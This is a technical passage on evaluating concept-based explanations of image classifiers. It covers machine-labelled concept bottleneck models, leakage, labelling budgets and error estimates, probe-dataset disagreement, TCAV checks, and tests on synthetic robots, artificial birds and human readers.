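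| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The average Shapes3d concept is present in 14% of images, so LLaVA-Phi3's precision of 13% is no better than guessing. Grounding DINO found more of the concepts, but over 80% of its detections were wrong. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly even on colours and simple shapes because the rendered scenes were too unlike the photographs in their training data. CLIP's figures may overstate its performance, because the researchers had to train a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's embeddings into yes-or-no labels.

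The excellent results on CUB call for some caution if the reference labels are class-level, because a model could then match them just by knowing the species. LLaVA-Phi3 was given the class in its prompt template, and Grounding DINO would have had the same advantage if it searched only for the concepts listed for each image's species, as it did in the original VLG-CBM.

The next table shows results for models trained on these labels. The class score is an F1 score. The concept score is the probability that an image with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Both scores come from a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 paper reports much lower concept scores for the same methods, probably because it calculates them differently, but expert labels rank first on all three sets there too. The leakage figures come from the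 2025 paper.

| Image set | Training labels | Class score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | expert | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
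| CUB | expert | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| CUB | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, both machine-labelled models predicted the person's gender better than the expert-labelled model did, but they did far worse on the concepts. On CUB, LF-CBM identified species almost as well as the expert-labelled model, although its concept scores were no better than guessing.

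To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They predicted the class from the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. Leakage is how much better the scores predict the class on average, scaled so that the maximum is 1. If the scores for three barely relevant attributes predict gender much better than the true labels do, the scores must contain extra information about gender.

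The model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers had a leakage of 0.99 on CelebA. The prompt may be one reason, since a labeller given the person's gender can include it in every answer. The tiny leakage values on CUB offer limited reassurance because the measure counts only information beyond what the true labels contain, and CUB's class-level labels already identify the species.

Debole and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet an accurate substitute for careful expert labels. This was fair for the small labellers they tested in 2025. They left out larger models because of the computing they required, so the error rates they measured should not be applied to a current model without a new check.

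### Naming a network's features and labelling some of the images

GPT-4.1 is a much stronger labeller than LLaVA-Phi3. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses GPT-4.1 both to name concepts and to label them. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds features from a few active directions at a time.

1. Train the autoencoder on the features of an existing classifier, and discard directions that almost never become active.
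2. For each remaining direction, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, which must not be the name of a class. Names with nearly the same meaning are then merged.
3. For each name, select up to 500 images that activate the direction and an equal number that don't. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each, and all other images stay blank.
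4. Train a concept detector with the blanks masked, then a linear classifier with few non-zero weights.

This produced 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet. With about 1,000 labels per concept, the label density is roughly 8% on CUB and 0.07% on ImageNet. Step 3 is a safeguard because a name is only a guess about what activates a direction. The detector learns from labels for the name, so a bad guess produces a different detector, which may still fit its name.

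The ImageNet model classified 72.2% of images correctly when an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of each class score, compared with 76.2% for the original network. The concept detectors also did well, scoring around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. But GPT-4.1 labelled the test images too, so if a detector had learned GPT-4.1's mistakes, the test would count them as correct.

The same paper tests class-dependent labelling by replacing every concept name in VLG-CBM with a meaningless phrase, such as "bird pizza", and running the detector as usual. The resulting model nearly matched the original network's accuracy on CUB, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. If the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, any label it produces identifies that species. When the detector searched every image for every phrase, accuracy dropped substantially.

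Random phrases are an easy control for any machine-labelled model. With labels that did not depend on the class, GPT-4.1's real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random ones when each prediction used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate, so accuracy with that many concepts is no evidence that their names mean anything.

GPT-4.1's own error rate is harder to determine. When shown images in grids of 25, it matched the workers' image-level labels on 293 of CUB's attributes 65.9% of the time given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when also given 25 example pictures. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

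In a related test, GPT-4.1 reported an attribute in 19.8% of ordinary images that people had labelled "absent". If half of the images in the grids had the attribute, an agreement of 69.5% implies a recall of about 59%. For an attribute with a base rate of 10%, 1,000 images would produce 59 correct reports and 178 false ones, a precision of 25%. The true precision is probably higher, because CUB's workers made many mistakes.

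The example pictures could also mislead the labeller. To test this, the researchers replaced five of the 25 examples with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the intended attribute in 23.2% of images that showed this other attribute, up from 19.8% with the usual examples. They call the difference negligible, but each of the 293 grids contained only one such image, so the data are also consistent with an increase of up to about eight points.

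Changing the labeller can matter more than changing the method. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy at five concepts from 73.7% to 71.4% on CUB, and from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 gave more of the features similar, generic names, so merging left 1,768 concepts for ImageNet, down from 2,648 with GPT-4.1.

### Keeping the list short

With 20,000 human judgements to spend, a list of 2,648 concepts gets fewer than eight judgements each, and a list of 40 gets 500. *AnyBottle* offers a way to shorten the list before anyone checks the names. It starts with a large pool of unnamed sparse-autoencoder features and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same network. It then adds features one at a time:

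1. Find the images where the current list reproduces the teacher's output worst.
2. Find the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the current list.
3. Collect the features that are active in those regions.
4. Add the one that best explains what is left of the teacher's output.

The score in step 4 is |c · R| / ‖c‖, where c is the vector of a feature's activations over all images, ‖c‖ is its Euclidean length, and R is the unexplained part of the teacher's output. Suppose R is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) over four images. A feature that is active only on the first two, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 1.4 / 1.41 = 0.99. One that is active on all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 1.4 / 2 = 0.70, so the more specific feature is chosen. For everyday objects, the eleventh round added a feature for a toothed chain, which helped to recognise chainsaws.

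The final classifier trains on concept lists cut off at random points, so it can stop early on easy images. Two concepts were enough for 90% confidence in a gorilla, while a polar bear needed 14 for 95%. Over six image sets, the method kept an average of 145 concepts and came closer to the teacher's accuracy than a version with randomly chosen features, which kept 231. On three of the sets, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the final accuracy, but skin lesions needed 135.

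AnyBottle copies any shortcut that the teacher uses. That is harmful in a new classifier but useful in an explanation, which should reveal the shortcut. AnyBottle can't select features that the autoencoder failed to find. An automated system names the features only after they are selected, and people still have to check those names, which is feasible for a few dozen.

### Spreading a few expert labels to other images

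VH-CBM, the model that Debole and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a vision-language model to decide which images are alike and leaves the labelling to experts. The reasoning is that CLIP may be wrong about whether a wing is black and still place birds with black wings close together. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every image with a pretrained model.
2. Have experts label all the concepts on 40 random images.
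3. For each concept, fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts unknown values from known ones nearby and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from these concept scores, using all the images with class labels.
5. Have experts label the most uncertain cases, then repeat from step 3.

In a Gaussian process, the influence of one image on another depends on the distance d between their embeddings:

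k = α² × exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

The method learns α, which sets the scale of the scores, and ρ, which sets how far a label spreads. With α = ρ = 1 and a single image labelled "present" (coded as 1, where 0 means nothing is known), an image at a distance of 0.5 gets a score of 0.88 and an uncertainty (variance) of 0.22. At a distance of 2, the score is 0.14 and the uncertainty 0.98, so the label has almost no effect. The full method also converts scores to probabilities and handles values that exclude each other, so strong evidence that an object is red counts against its being blue.

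To pick the next labels, VH-CBM draws 95 random images and ranks every image-concept pair by uncertainty. On CelebA that is 95 × 39 = 3,705 pairs, and experts label the 2,340 most uncertain, the same number as for 60 complete images. After five rounds they have done the work of labelling 340 images. The table gives concept scores at that point, using CLIP embeddings:

| Image set | Share labelled | Best machine-labelled model | VH-CBM | All expert labels |
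|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Labelling about 1% of the images therefore recovered most of what the machine labels had lost on Shapes3d, and more than half on CelebA. CUB is again the least informative case, because spreading labels to similar birds may amount to recognising the species.

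Much of the benefit seems to come from combining good embeddings with real labels, whichever model connects them. Debole and colleagues also trained plain linear classifiers on the same embeddings and a similar number of labels. The Gaussian process was more accurate in six of eight comparisons. But with embeddings from DINOv3, a network trained only on images, the linear classifiers matched or beat it on CelebA and skin lesions. The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration, or how closely its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Its calibration error on CelebA was 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the linear classifiers.

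Labelling uncertain pairs rather than random images raised the concepts' F1 scores by one to three points with CLIP embeddings. With DINOv3, it lowered them by two to four points on three datasets and made no difference on CUB. Uncertain pairs are also a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate base rates or error rates.

### Class accuracy hides a shortage of concept labels

Class accuracy is a poor guide to when an analyst can stop adding labels. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an experiment on a bottleneck model, which computes a map for each concept and averages it to get the concept score. In training, the model also uses masks that outline where each concept appears. It learns to respond inside the mask and not outside it, and to lower its score more when the masked region is blurred than when another part of the object is.

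The experiments kept the concept labels and masks on 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training images and used only class labels for the rest. The table compares the 5% setting with full labels. Concept precision is mean average precision (mAP), and a location hit means that a window around the map's peak touches the right region.

| Image set | Class accuracy, 5% and 100% | Concept precision, 5% and 100% | Location hits, 5% and 100% |
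|---|---|---|---|
| PACO (objects) | 88.6, 88.3 | 78.8, 88.5 | 68.8, 83.6 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 96.3, 96.5 | 80.7, 90.1 | 80.9, 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (building facades) | 91.9, 93.5 | 47.2, 81.5 | 67.9, 91.3 |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 94.8, 94.6 | 97.4, 99.4 | 98.4, 99.6 |
| CUB | 84.9, 85.9 | 23.0, 32.0 | 85.5, 98.4 |
| CelebA | 41.9, 41.2 | 63.4, 73.2 | 99.8, 99.9 |

Class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of full supervision at every level of concept labelling, while concept precision on the building facades rose by 34 points as labels were added. Someone who watched only class accuracy would have stopped at 53 labelled facades. The model at that point classified architectural style accurately but was unreliable about the arches and columns used to explain its predictions. Joint training can produce this gap because every image still had a class label.

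Masks improved location hits on CUB far more than extra concept labels did. Without masks, the hit rate was 13.4% with 5% of the concept labels and 17.8% with all of them. Adding masks to 200 images raised it to 81.7%. Concept precision depended on the number of concept labels and barely changed when masks were added.

The location scores are somewhat generous, because the window covers 16% of the image and near misses count. Yan and colleagues ran each of these settings only once, and 1.6 points on the facades corresponds to about five test images. Neither caveat affects the main contrast, which appears on all six sets to some degree.

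### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 images, 100 candidate concepts and enough money for 20,000 human judgements. Labelling every image for every concept by hand would take a million judgements. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method applies to any budget.

The list of concepts can be shortened without using any of the judgements, by removing those that a photograph can't show, merging duplicates, and keeping the 40 that matter most for the question.

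A vision-language model should label every image for every concept, using a prompt that doesn't mention the class and leaving the label blank when the answer is unclear. At GPT-4.1's prices, 400,000 labels cost about $56 if the images are sent in grids, or $1,400 if they are sent one at a time.

**Check a random sample for each concept (8,000 judgements).** Draw 50 images that the machine labelled "present" and 150 that it labelled "absent", and have people judge them without seeing the machine's answer. The "absent" sample is larger because that group usually contains far more images, so a small error rate there can hide many missed cases. If the machine reports the concept in P images and not in the other N, p is the share of checked "present" labels that are right, and m is the share of checked "absent" labels that are wrong, then:

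precision = p

recall = P × p / (P × p + N × m)

| Concept | Labelled present | Correct, of 50 | Missed, of 150 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden | 4,000 | 47 | 3 | 94% | 97% |
| striped | 1,000 | 35 | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| cracked | 200 | 10 | 0 | 20% | unclear |

For "striped", the estimate is 1,000 × 0.7 = 700 correct reports and 9,000 × 0.04 = 360 missed cases. This gives a base rate of 10.6%, close to the machine's 10%, even though the machine misses about a third of the striped things and nearly a third of its reports are false. The recall of 66% is uncertain because six misses in 150 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 8%, which puts recall between roughly 48% and 81%.

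For "cracked", finding no misses in 150 images still leaves room for misses in up to 2% of images. That would be 196 missed cases compared with 40 correct reports, so recall could be as low as 17%. Checking more random images would settle this inefficiently, so the analyst should either search deliberately for cracked objects or drop the concept.

The errors should also be compared between classes. If the label "striped" is right for 90% of zebras and 30% of horses, the labels contain information about the class and will distort the weights. A sample of 50 is too small to check many classes separately, but it can show a difference between the classes where the concept is expected and the rest.

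If 20 concepts are good enough, five are hopeless and 15 are like "striped", where human labels can help, one could collect 500 human judgements for each of those 15, or 7,500 in total. Some of each 500 can go to uncertain cases. A linear classifier or a Gaussian process trained on image embeddings with these judgements would then replace the machine's labels for the 15 concepts.

The 15 need another check, with 200 new random images for each (3,000 judgements), split between "present" and "absent" as before. Reusing images that helped to train the replacement would make it look too accurate.

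**Outlining some regions (1,500 judgements).** If drawing an outline takes as long as making five judgements, this budget covers 300 outlines. They should be used for concepts whose location matters to the explanation, such as the colour of a particular part.

A team can decide whether to ask for more money by training the 15 detectors once with half of their human labels and once with all of them, then comparing concept precision on the second check. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, using all the labels instead of half added 1.2 points for Pascal-Part and 4.1 for the building facades. A gain like the one on the facades is a reason to keep labelling, even if class accuracy has stopped improving.

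## Testing whether the explanation holds: other images, rare concepts, known answers and human readers

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs on one set of labelled images, yet an analyst who repeats the work on another set may get a quite different explanation. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the images and their labels. Repeating the analysis on other images is one of several tests an explanation should pass before anyone relies on it.

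### One network, two probe datasets

In the study behind the bedroom example, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier, a ResNet18, with two probe datasets. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103. Both are part of Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

The weighted lists of concepts had little in common. The concepts with the largest weights for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was among the main concepts for cornfields only with Pascal, where dogs are far more common.

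Network Dissection named 123 units with both ADE20k and Pascal, and for 60 of them the two names were very different. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171).

A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could explain such a result. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this idea in an earlier version of the paper's supplement, which counts 69 conflicting units instead of 60, and found that only seven passed the threshold for both names. That number may be too low, because the two datasets use different words for some objects. ADE20k uses the label "autobus" for a bus, which is probably why "bus" scores exactly zero there, even for units that respond to cars. Analysts should match the two vocabularies before they compare names.

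The concept vectors from the two datasets also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 between vectors for the same concept, across 32 fairly common concepts. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two random directions among 512 features typically have a similarity within about 0.09 of zero, so the vectors for the same concept were hardly more alike than random ones. Both sets still detected the concepts well. On average, they ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

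Two detectors can rank images almost identically even when their vectors have low similarity. Suppose one feature varies between 0 and 10 and another hardly varies at all. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) will then produce nearly the same ranking, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. But if the class score rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in either feature, a step along the first vector raises the score by 4 and a step along the second lowers it by 2, so the two vectors would give opposite TCAV results. Comparing the conclusions as well as the vectors is therefore useful, and repeating the comparison with two halves of a single dataset shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.

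When two datasets disagree, the ceiling from the network's own features helps to choose between them. Ramaswamy and colleagues report a ceiling of 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. ADE20k is probably closer to the network's training images. Pascal's bedroom pictures, for instance, tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed and little of the room.

These results come from one small network in 2022, so the figure of 60 in 123 may not apply to other networks. Later work on concept vectors gives more reasons to expect such disagreements.

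### Detecting a concept without representing it

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how a vector can be accurate for the wrong reasons. They trained a linear classifier to detect horses from a ResNet50's features, using 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 more images that had no horse label but were mistaken for horses by the classifier. They trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images without horses, so none of its training images were labelled as horses.

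Across 148 objects from Broden, the second kind of classifier was right for 74% of test images, compared with 81% for the first kind and 50% for guessing. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which is higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary concept vector captures therefore seems to be the scenery around the concept, such as grass around horses or roads under cars. Pascal and ADE20k photographs have different scenery, which would help explain why their vectors differ.

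Missing labels may exaggerate the result, since some of the second classifier's examples may have contained horses that annotators overlooked. Checking the 50 images for each concept would show how often this happened.

Collecting more negatives solves only part of the problem. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a vector is inversely proportional to the number of random images. TCAV scores can remain unstable even with many random images, so averaging several runs is still worthwhile. The proof also treats the images that show the concept as fixed. If there are only 20 striped images, adding random images can't show how another 20 striped images would have changed the result.

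### How uncertain a rare concept is

Suppose a detector finds an attribute in seven of the ten test images that show it. Its recall is 70%, but ten images are a small sample. If k of n images are hits and p = k / n, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs between the two values of:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Hits | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
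| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

With ten images that show the attribute, the detector could be missing more than half of the cases or almost none. Adding images without the attribute does not narrow this range, because recall depends only on images that show it. If 1% of images show the attribute, an analyst needs to check about 10,000 random images to find 100 examples.

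Splitting the data makes the shortage worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of the images for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The average scene concept in Broden has 38 images, so a similar split would leave about eight for testing. The formula also assumes independent images, but ten frames from one video of a striped cat may carry little more information than one.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

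If a network recognises a bathroom by first detecting a toilet, it should be able to detect toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18. They compared the average precision of these classifiers with the scene classifier's average precision on scene classes, after adjusting every concept and class to a base rate of 1 in 365.

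The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On CUB, with a base rate of 1 in 200, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in their explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The researchers looked at ten scenes in this way, and every explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes.

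The absolute figures look worse than they are, because precision is low for anything rare. A detector that fires on 90% of images with a concept and 4% of those without it has a precision of 6% at a base rate of 1 in 365. The gap between concepts and classes is more informative, but the comparison favours the classes. All of the scene classifier's layers were trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing features, sometimes trained on little more than ten positive images. Missing labels would also lower the measured precision.

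So the gap does not prove that the network ignores toilets. Sparse labels may partly explain it, or the network may respond to white porcelain without distinguishing toilets from sinks. In either case, the available labels give weak support for the claim that the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets.

### Chance winners

Naming a unit means searching through hundreds of concepts for the best match, and some concepts will match well by luck. Suppose a unit fires on a random 10% of images, regardless of concept. For a concept with ten images, the probability that the unit fires on at least four of them is 1.3%. With 500 such concepts, about six will reach this level, and there is a 56% chance that the unit fires on at least half of the images for some concept. An analyst who looked only at the best match could see the unit fire on five of ten "spiral" images, five times its usual rate.

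If each concept had 1,000 images, the best of the 500 would typically reach only about 13%. Rare concepts are therefore more likely to score high by chance, and a search over both common and rare concepts will tend to pick a rare one when the unit has no real match.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between how well a concept matches a unit on the probe dataset and how well it matches in general, assuming that the images are an independent random sample. The limit depends on the number of concepts and on how quickly the matching score converges as images are added.

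For a simple score, such as the share of a concept's images on which the unit fires, a standard inequality gives a rough idea of the sampling error. With C concepts and n images for each, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured share is within √(ln(40C) / (2n)) of its true value. This margin is 4.3 percentage points for one concept with 1,000 images, 7.3 points for 1,000 concepts with 1,000 images each, and 73 points for 1,000 concepts with ten images each. Searching a long list of concepts therefore adds little error if every concept has plenty of images, but the results are almost meaningless if most have only ten.

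The usual remedy is to choose a unit's name using some of the images and report its score on the rest. The "spiral" unit would fire on about one in ten of the new spiral images, which would make the mistake obvious. But if a concept has only ten images, splitting them in half leaves five for the second score, which will be too uncertain to confirm much. It is better to set a minimum number of images per concept before the search begins, or to collect new images for the concepts chosen.

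*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) named 64 units with the help of SUN2012, a labelled set of scenes, and then tested the names on pictures from Google Images. It counted a name as confirmed if the unit responded to at least 80% of the pictures of that concept. 32 units met this threshold, and 29 of them also responded significantly more strongly to the named concept than to others. An earlier experiment with ADE20k had confirmed 19, but it used a different network, so the difference can't be attributed to the images.

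The 80% rule is lenient because it ignores how often a unit responds to pictures without the named concept. The unit named "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of pictures of snowy mountains and to 53% of other pictures. If half the pictures showed snowy mountains, only 64% of the unit's responses would be to them.

New images must also be separate from those used in earlier steps. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain classifications of bees with rules written by experts, and weigh each rule by the measured error rates of the concept detectors. They acknowledge that their bee images were not fully independent, which could make such error rates look too low.

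### Entangled concepts and layers that disagree

Testing on held-out images cannot reveal an error that affects the old and new images alike. If every red object in both sets is a triangle, a vector for "red" will be mistaken for a vector for "triangle", however many images are tested. *Explaining Explainability*, by Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, calls such concepts entangled and studies them with Elements, a program that draws simple shapes and lets the researcher choose which colours, textures and shapes occur together.

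They trained networks on different versions of these drawings to recognise striped triangles. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score, although the class wasn't defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used colour. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it might still have treated red as extra evidence. Changing only the colour of the triangles would show whether it did.

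Comparing the concept vectors can reveal entanglement before anyone calculates a TCAV score. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" rose as the two occurred together more often. Mutually exclusive colours tended to have negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of layer can also change the answer. In a ResNet50, the "striped" vector for one late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" more likely, while vectors for earlier layers suggested no effect. All the vectors detected stripes with over 96% accuracy, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the conflict.

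To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues count the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random vectors, and calculate:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they are evenly split. For 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet50, the average was 0.868, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower. On the drawn shapes, the average was 0.841, and 23% were 0.5 or lower. Testing most concepts would therefore give the same answer in most layers, but an analyst who tests only one layer can't tell which concepts are the exceptions.

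### A skin-lesion classifier with plausible scores

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They used skin photographs with expert labels for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. They also labelled three things that a network should ignore: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They built each vector from 70 images of its concept.

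The detectors for the clinical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the negatives were random skin images, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled "absent" for the feature, still well below the 80% to 90% for rulers and dark edges.

The TCAV scores looked convincing with both kinds of negatives. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a dermatologist would expect. But with the "absent" negatives, the vector for regular blood vessels was most similar to the vector for its opposite, irregular blood vessels. This similarity disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vectors were alike because they shared negatives, and conclude that neither set of clinical vectors gives meaningful scores.

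Sharing negatives could have this effect because regular and irregular vessels are both visible, whereas the skin used as negatives has no visible vessels. Both vectors may mostly represent that difference. To test whether regularity matters, the analyst would need to use irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones.

The case also shows that a plausible result is weak evidence. Someone who expected the network to reason like a dermatologist would have seen the scores as support and had little reason to examine the vectors.

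### Robots with a known rule

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a correct explanation should contain. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", and choosing the formula that determines a robot's type from its body parts. Each of the 7,680 different robots has nine parts, and each part takes one of two forms. The feet, for example, are either pointy or flat, but each form comes in five designs.

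The benchmark can simulate an incomplete vocabulary. The training images included only six of the ten foot designs, while the test images included all ten. An annotator who had seen only the training images might list each of the six designs as a concept, without noticing that what matters is whether the foot is pointy. When a robot with a new design appears, all six labels are correctly marked "absent", so the label table doesn't show what kind of foot it has.

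This affected 40% of the test robots. Even after someone had corrected every concept, a bottleneck model correctly identified only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. A model trained on the concepts in the formula correctly identified 91% of the affected robots and 93% of the others. An ordinary network without concepts correctly identified 88% of all robots, so the incomplete vocabulary removed the advantage that corrections should have given.

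Models that pass extra information around the concepts did not solve the problem. The embeddings of a concept embedding model contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a classifier trained on robots with those feet could recover it with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the information was in a form that the rest of the model had not learned to use.

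Skirzyński and colleagues also compared five ways of obtaining the concepts. The table shows the model's accuracy, first without corrections and then with every concept corrected by someone who is always right or by a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time. The last three rows use a label-free bottleneck model, and the others use a standard one.

| Source of the concepts | No corrections | Perfect corrections | 80% expert |
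|---|---|---|---|
| The true formula | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Discovered by annotators | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Discovered, but labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

With machine-made labels, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the models less accurate. Rounding each original score to present or absent lowered accuracy by a similar amount, although it didn't change which concepts the models judged present. The models had relied on leakage in the exact scores, which any correction destroys. The same drop occurred on two real datasets.

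A correction test is therefore a good way to find out whether the named concepts contribute to the model's predictions, provided that the model responds to corrections. The concept embedding model kept its accuracy of about 85% on all three machine-made sets, partly because it needed corrections for only about 5% of the robots. We can therefore conclude little about the quality of the concepts from its stable accuracy.

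The average accuracy of whoever makes the corrections can also be a misleading guide to how much the corrections help. A language model and the simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. But with the concepts from the formula and those discovered by annotators, the expert's answers recovered 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The language model was no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that the bottleneck model most often got wrong.

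Skirzyński and colleagues warn that methods may perform worse on real data than on their drawings, so the benchmark is more useful for finding out why a method fails than for predicting how often it will fail on real data.

### Removing parts from artificial birds

Even when we know the rule that defines a class, a network may have learned a different one. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures the network's behaviour directly by removing parts from computer-generated birds. Its 50 species each have a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Blacking out part of a photograph, as in the tests on CUB, creates an image unlike anything the network has seen, so a change in output may be a reaction to the black patch. *FunnyBirds* instead renders the bird again without the part, and includes birds with missing parts in the training images.

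One of their tests removes each part in turn and records how far the score for the correct species falls. It then compares the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, the score is:

0.5 + ρ / 2

Suppose that removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the class score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An explanation that ranks the parts in this order but swaps the wings and tail has a ρ of 0.9 and a test score of 0.95. Random orders would have an average test score of 0.5. Other tests check whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to preserve the prediction, and whether it also marks parts that make no difference.

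Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, mostly heatmaps. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all were weak at ranking those areas by importance. The models were from 2023 or earlier, so the tests would be worth repeating on current ones. The researchers also examined a network that explains its decisions by matching patches of a new image to patches from training images. The two patches touched the same part of a bird in only 510 of 1,000 cases.

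Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing just one may hardly change the score, so both will look unimportant. Removing them together would reveal the effect. The test also can't separate the attributes of a part, because removing a red wing removes its colour and shape at once. Testing whether red matters requires recolouring the wing instead of removing it.

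### Whether people can use the explanation

An explanation that passes all these tests may still be too hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to tick which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in photographs. For each of four classes, a program added up the weights of the ticked concepts, and the participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

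| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Match with the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | none | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the highest total to the class the model had predicted. The researchers had chosen images where the true labels always led to the right class, so every failure came from the ticks. An unticked concept counted as absent, so participants who overlooked a concept created the same kind of false absence as annotators who leave a label blank.

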